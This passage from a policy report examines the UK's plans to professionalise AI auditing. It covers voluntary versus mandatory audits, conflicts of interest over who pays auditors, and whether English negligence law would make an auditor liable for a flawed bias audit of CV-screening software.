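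The change matters because DSIT had left the government to find ways of putting the guidelines on information access into practice, and to decide whether training needed more public money, once the Consortium finished. The code is also supposed to have government backing. If the sponsor is BIST, it will have to work with the Cabinet Office on any plan to use public sector contracts to support the profession.

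### Can the profession grow without compulsory audits?

The government's case for voluntary steps follows from its wider AI policy. In October 2025, Narayan told Parliament that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, under rules such as data protection and equality law (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In May 2026, he described a wider assurance sector as one part of responsible AI development, alongside the AI Security Institute and regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief, *Artificial intelligence*). On this view, assurance supports the regulators and does not need its own law.

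There are also practical reasons to wait. A law that requires audits has to define them, and lawmakers may choose a poor definition. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the measure, a ratio of selection rates like the one in the CV-screening example. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees saw the law as a useful start, but many thought the measure inadequate. One objected that the measure ignores accuracy, so a tool that rejected good candidates of both sexes equally often could pass. Another interviewee complained that the audit requirements in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, were so demanding that the four biggest accounting and consulting firms had taken most of the work.

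techUK, which represents technology companies, argues that demand for AI assurance is already growing, but it gave no figures. It says that investors ask for evidence of assurance before they invest, insurers consider it when they decide what to cover, and buyers are starting to put AI governance into contracts. It sees particular interest in defence, finance, health and other regulated sectors. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) concluded that a range of factors limit both the supply of assurance and the demand for it.

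*Going pro?* is a more direct but limited test of the voluntary approach. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors, model evaluators, and people who work on standards or sell training and certification. Many of these interviewees would profit from a larger market, and the study acknowledges that their incentives may not match the field's. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners expect, but they cannot show whether certified auditors do better work.

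Nearly all interviewees thought some form of certification or accreditation would help, but they saw regulation and market forces as the main drivers of a profession. Most doubted they could rely on regulation while governments were moving away from it. Two said companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and legal liability. One, who works on audit certification, wanted mandatory annual audits from 2027, using the years before then to train enough auditors. Groves and colleagues did not adopt this proposal. Four of their seven recommendations concern skills, modular certification, training and standards, and two concern persuading more organizations to use assurance, partly by showing that it benefits their business. The last is to build an ethical culture.

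The study's evidence suggests that voluntary demand depends on regulation more than the recommendations imply. Two interviewees said the market was better developed in well-regulated industries, and one gave banks and healthcare companies as examples. These companies may choose to buy AI audits, but partly because they already answer to a regulator. Groves and colleagues also use car safety to show that industry can lead. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let its competitors use the patent. But Britain did not require drivers to wear a belt until 1983, and Groves and colleagues credit both the invention and the laws with saving lives.

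Voluntary demand can also encourage minimal compliance. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001 has spread although no British law requires it, but one auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria by doing either very little or an enormous amount. A client who only needs a certificate to show an investor has little reason to do more than the minimum. The organizers of a register of auditors would face the same pressure, and might lower the entry requirements to attract members.

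BCS wants to go further than the voluntary scheme it is leading. Its policy recommendations would require AI practitioners to be professionally registered, and its *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* proposes making registration and a code of conduct a condition of all public sector technology roles, including those of contractors. In September 2026, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, called on the AI industry to professionalize so that the public could have confidence in the technology (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*).

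The law could require auditors to register, require companies to hire auditors, or both. Compulsory registration alone would keep out some bad auditors but make the rest more expensive, and companies could respond by having no audit at all. If audits were compulsory but anyone could do them, companies would have a reason to choose the cheapest. A law that required both would need an agreed standard of competence, which the Consortium has yet to produce.

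The government could start by requiring an audit from a registered auditor when it buys AI for decisions such as recruitment or benefits. This would create demand for audits without requiring them across the whole economy, and the standard could change with each round of contracts. Groves and colleagues recommended using procurement in this way and named AI Management Essentials, which DSIT later dropped, as a tool that could help.

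## Who answers when an assessment is wrong

An auditor who misses a serious fault in an AI system could have to answer to the client, a professional body, an accreditor, an injured third party or a regulator. The government's plans mostly concern the professional body. In its 2024 market report and 2025 roadmap, DSIT did not say who should pay for the harm a bad audit causes. It also set no penalty for poor work and did not require auditors to carry insurance.

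| Who the auditor answers to | What they can do | What the UK plans provide |
|---|---|---|
| The client | Sue for breach of contract | Nothing new |
| A professional body | Discipline a member or remove them from a register | A voluntary code and a process for registration, both in preparation |
| An accreditor | Suspend or withdraw its approval of a firm | Nothing new, because DSIT put off accrediting assurance firms |
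| An injured third party | Sue for negligence, if the auditor owed them a duty of care | Nothing new |
| A regulator | Investigate and punish breaches of the rules it enforces | No regulator for AI auditors |

CDEI discussed liability only in passing in its extended 2021 roadmap. It listed concern about who would be liable for harm among the pressures on companies that use AI, and predicted that customers would want assurance providers to be accountable, but it didn't propose how to make them accountable. That is now the job of the Consortium, whose remit for the code of ethics covers "independence and accountability", according to BCS.

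The code could make a practical difference by requiring assurance firms to carry insurance. DSIT found that most specialist assurance firms are small. A firm with five employees cannot pay a large court award from its own funds. The Consortium could model the requirement on the insurance rule for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 42006.

### Who pays the auditor

In the CV-screening example, the vendor chose the auditor, paid the fee and picked the records. The government would call this third-party assurance because the auditor is a separate firm. Groves and colleagues define a third party more strictly, as a reviewer that has no contract with the organization under review. They would call the vendor's auditor a second party, though they accept that the distinction is often unclear in practice.

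CDEI counted conflicts of interest among the tensions that "do not go away even in mature ecosystems". It gave two examples of failure: credit rating agencies giving top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and Volkswagen deceiving emissions testers. The rating agencies are the closer parallel to AI assurance because they were the assessors, and the banks that sold the securities paid them and could take their business elsewhere.

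There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects their results. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone.

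A code of ethics could copy only some of this. It could forbid fees that depend on a favourable result and bar auditors from assessing systems they had advised on. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees already considered the difference between helping a client prepare for an audit and carrying it out to be basic knowledge for an auditor. But a code for individuals cannot stop the vendor from choosing a more lenient firm next year. A public body buying AI could go further by choosing the auditor itself and adding the fee to the cost of the contract.

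The conflict is sharper when the assessor also builds AI. Developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in the UK, at 43% of firms. DSIT suggested that this may be because they can see how models are made, but warned that in-house suppliers may tolerate more risk than the people who use the system. The figure does not separate developers that assess their own products from those that sell tools or services to others. A developer that assesses a competitor's product also has a conflict, but its incentive is to be harsh.

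Participants in the 2024 focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. One of them asked, "Who is accountable when it goes wrong?" DSIT used the answers to argue for independent firms, but those firms also have a profit motive, and DSIT did not answer the question about accountability.

### What removal from a register can do

If the Consortium sets up a register, the professional body that runs it could remove an auditor who broke the code. Clients who check the register would then hire someone else, and the auditor would be ineligible for contracts that require registration.

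An auditor who lost their registration could keep selling the same service and calling themselves an "AI auditor", because the title is not protected. They could not still claim to be registered, because the general law on misleading marketing covers such false claims. CDEI explained in 2021 that chartered status, unlike a licence, is not required to practise. It thought a voluntary system was probably desirable, since compulsory credentials could keep out innovative firms. However, a voluntary system also lets the worst auditors avoid discipline by never joining.

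Groves and colleagues concluded that any certification scheme will need a way to enforce its rules against malpractice. Two of their interviewees suggested that regulators could do this, but no British regulator has that role. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate how the auditor in the CV-screening example handled applicants' personal data, and it could also investigate the vendor and the employer. But an auditor who handles data lawfully does not break data protection law by reaching a wrong conclusion.

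Financial audit works differently because the law requires large companies to have their accounts audited and allows only registered auditors to do it. An auditor of AI systems who lost their registration could still take on new clients. In October 2023 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates financial auditors, fined KPMG a record £21 million for its audits of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company. It also fined the lead partner £350,000 and excluded him from the accountants' professional body for ten years.

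The Carillion case also shows the limits of a much stronger system. The fines came more than five years after the company collapsed in January 2018, too late to warn anyone, and they did not compensate its creditors. Its liquidators had to bring their own £1.3 billion negligence claim against KPMG, which settled.

### When a careless statement leads to liability

To win a negligence claim in England and Wales, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant was careless, and that this carelessness caused their loss. Bad audits often cause purely financial loss, and the courts are much more reluctant to find a duty of care for that than for physical injury.

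The starting point is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy. The bank gave a favourable reply "without responsibility", and the agency lost money when the customer failed. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that someone who gives information can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even if they have no contract. The agency still lost the case because of the bank's disclaimer.

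*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited this duty. Caparo bought shares in a company and took it over, then said that the audited accounts had shown a profit when there was really a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty because the accounts were meant to let the shareholders as a body oversee the company, and Caparo had used them to make an investment. A duty to everyone who might read the accounts could have exposed the auditors to claims of any size from strangers. An auditor normally owes a duty only if it knows who will receive its statement, or at least what group they belong to, and what they will use it for.

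Two later cases concern people who inspect things for safety. *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1995, involved the *Nicholas H*, a loaded cargo ship whose hull cracked in February 1986. A surveyor for a classification society, an organization that sets and checks standards for ships, recommended permanent repairs. The shipowners resisted because this would have meant unloading the cargo and dry-docking the ship. The surveyor then let the ship sail with temporary repairs. The welding cracked the next day, and the ship sank within a week.

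The shipowners could limit their liability and paid about $500,000 of the roughly $6 million claim, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest. The courts assumed for the sake of argument that the surveyor had been negligent and that the loss was physical and foreseeable. The House of Lords still held, by four to one, that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care. The cargo owners had no contact with the society and had relied on the shipowners to look after the cargo, as the case summary *Marc Rich and Co Ag and Others v Bishop Rock Marine* explains.

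The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Perrett v. Collins and Others*, published in Lloyd's Law Reports (1998). The first defendant had built an aircraft from a kit, an inspector had certified it as airworthy, and it crashed and injured a passenger. The court held that the inspector and the association that issued the certificate owed the passenger a duty. It refused to extend the reasoning in *Marc Rich* to personal injury.

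### The CV-screening audit in court

The vendor has the clearest legal claim against the auditor but may be the least likely party to sue. A firm that sells a service must by law use reasonable care and skill, unless the contract changes this duty. A competent auditor would have asked how the vendor chose the 200 records, or at least warned that they might be unrepresentative. But the auditor would reply that the vendor ordered a test of those records and got one, with correct arithmetic. If the vendor had picked them to get a clean report, it would have little basis for complaining that it was misled. The contract may also cap the auditor's liability.

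The employer's position depends on what the auditor knew. If the auditor sent the report to this employer, knowing the employer would use it to decide whether to buy the software, *Hedley Byrne* supports a duty of care. If the vendor put the report on its website and the employer found it there, the employer looks more like Caparo. The law is unsettled between these extremes, for example where the auditor knows the vendor will show the report to potential customers but doesn't know which ones. The employer has one advantage over Caparo, which is that the main purpose of a bias audit is often to persuade customers.

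The auditor would probably have added a disclaimer. Courts can reject an unreasonable one, as they did in *Smith v Bush* (1989), where a surveyor working for a mortgage lender had to compensate the buyer of a modest house. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclaimer against a business, which could have commissioned its own audit. An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for a contract that gives it the right to rely on the report. The Consortium could put that advice in its guidelines for buyers.

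A woman whom the software wrongly rejected would find it hardest to sue the auditor. She has lost the chance of a job, which is a financial loss, and has probably never seen the report. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that explains how English law applies to new technology, discussed financial loss in a draft statement on AI. CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarizes its view that a claimant generally needs a "special relationship" in which the defendant has assumed responsibility. *Marc Rich* also weakens her case, since the cargo owners lost even though their loss was physical. *Perrett* would help her more if the system had injured her, as a faulty medical device might. Even then, a court might treat her case differently because an aircraft needs a certificate to fly, while most AI systems do not need an audit.

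Her best precedent may be *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that a company owed a former employee a duty of care when it wrote him a reference. He had not relied on the reference himself, but he lost work because it was carelessly written. However, the company had employed him and was writing about him, whereas the CV-screening auditor wrote about software and knew nothing of this applicant. A court would have to extend the law to find that the auditor owed her a duty, and probably would not.

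She does have a claim against the employer under the Equality Act 2010 if the software discriminated against women, and the employer cannot defeat that claim by showing that it bought an audited product. The Act also covers people who knowingly help others discriminate, but an auditor who was merely careless has not done so knowingly. If the employer has to compensate her, it will need its own claim against the auditor to recover the money.

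No English court appears to have decided whether an AI auditor owes a duty to anyone except its client. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports the Commission's concern about "liability gaps", where an autonomous system causes harm and no person is legally responsible. The discussion paper proposed no reforms, according to Hill Dickinson's *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2025), and does not appear to cover auditors. The applicant's case is not such a gap, because the employer is responsible.

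The law firm Freshfields reports that the Law Commission is also reviewing product liability and will consider AI. The review could make it easier to sue developers for defective software, but it would be less likely to affect auditors, because they sell a service.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) names the authors). The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, chairs it, but its statements do not bind the courts. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. The statement does not appear to treat auditors separately.

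Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* describes a principle, added in the final statement, for cases in which several parties have each contributed to a single harm. It might help a claimant who could not prove that the audit alone had caused her loss. But it applies only to parties who have breached a duty of care, so she would still have to show that the auditor owed her one.

### Whether Parliament should make auditors liable

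Parliament could settle the matter by specifying in law to whom an AI auditor owes a duty. Lord Lloyd, who dissented in *Marc Rich*, gave the best reasons for doing so, although he was discussing ships and had no statute in mind. He thought the relationship between the surveyor and the cargo owners was "very close indeed". The surveyor knew the ship was loaded. His first report had in practice kept it in port, because the shipowners risked losing their insurance if they ignored it, and his second report allowed it to sail. Lord Lloyd did not think the shipowners' own responsibility for the cargo excused the surveyor. He also dismissed as "mere guess work" the prediction that insurance costs would be passed on to shipowners.

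The same reasoning applies to an auditor when an employer needs only the auditor's clean report before it starts using a system. The auditor only has to draw a proper sample to prevent the harm. Liability would also apply to auditors who never join a register.

However, the surveyor was dealing with one ship and one cargo, whereas a single report on recruitment software could affect every applicant to every employer that buys the software. As long as audits are voluntary, the cost of covering the auditor's risk of being sued could also lead some vendors to skip the audit, which would leave applicants without an audit or an auditor to sue.

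Lord Steyn, who gave the majority's reasons in *Marc Rich*, argued against a duty of care. He expected classification societies to become defendants in many cargo claims and to need an extra layer of insurance, and he feared they would work more defensively. AI auditors might also become defensive, checking documents and avoiding difficult judgements about whether a system is fair. Small firms might be unable to get insurance, since insurers have few past claims to base prices on. The largest accounting and consulting firms could absorb the cost and would probably gain business.

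Part of this argument does not carry over. Lord Steyn gave weight to the society's status as a non-profit body working for the safety of lives and ships at sea, whereas most AI auditors are commercial firms. Parliament can also limit a duty in ways that a court deciding a single case cannot. In 2013 the EU gave investors a right to damages from credit rating agencies, but only for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of its rules. British company law lets shareholders agree to a cap on their auditor's liability if the cap is fair and reasonable.

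A duty to customers whom the auditor expects to rely on the report, with capped liability and compulsory insurance, would answer most of Lord Steyn's objections. It would do little directly for rejected applicants, but an employer that could recover its losses from the auditor would have more reason to insist on a good audit. The main obstacle is that courts would need to know what a reasonably careful auditor does. They could work this out in the CV-screening case, because the need for a representative sample is basic statistics. To judge a disputed choice between measures of fairness, they would need professional standards that do not yet exist.
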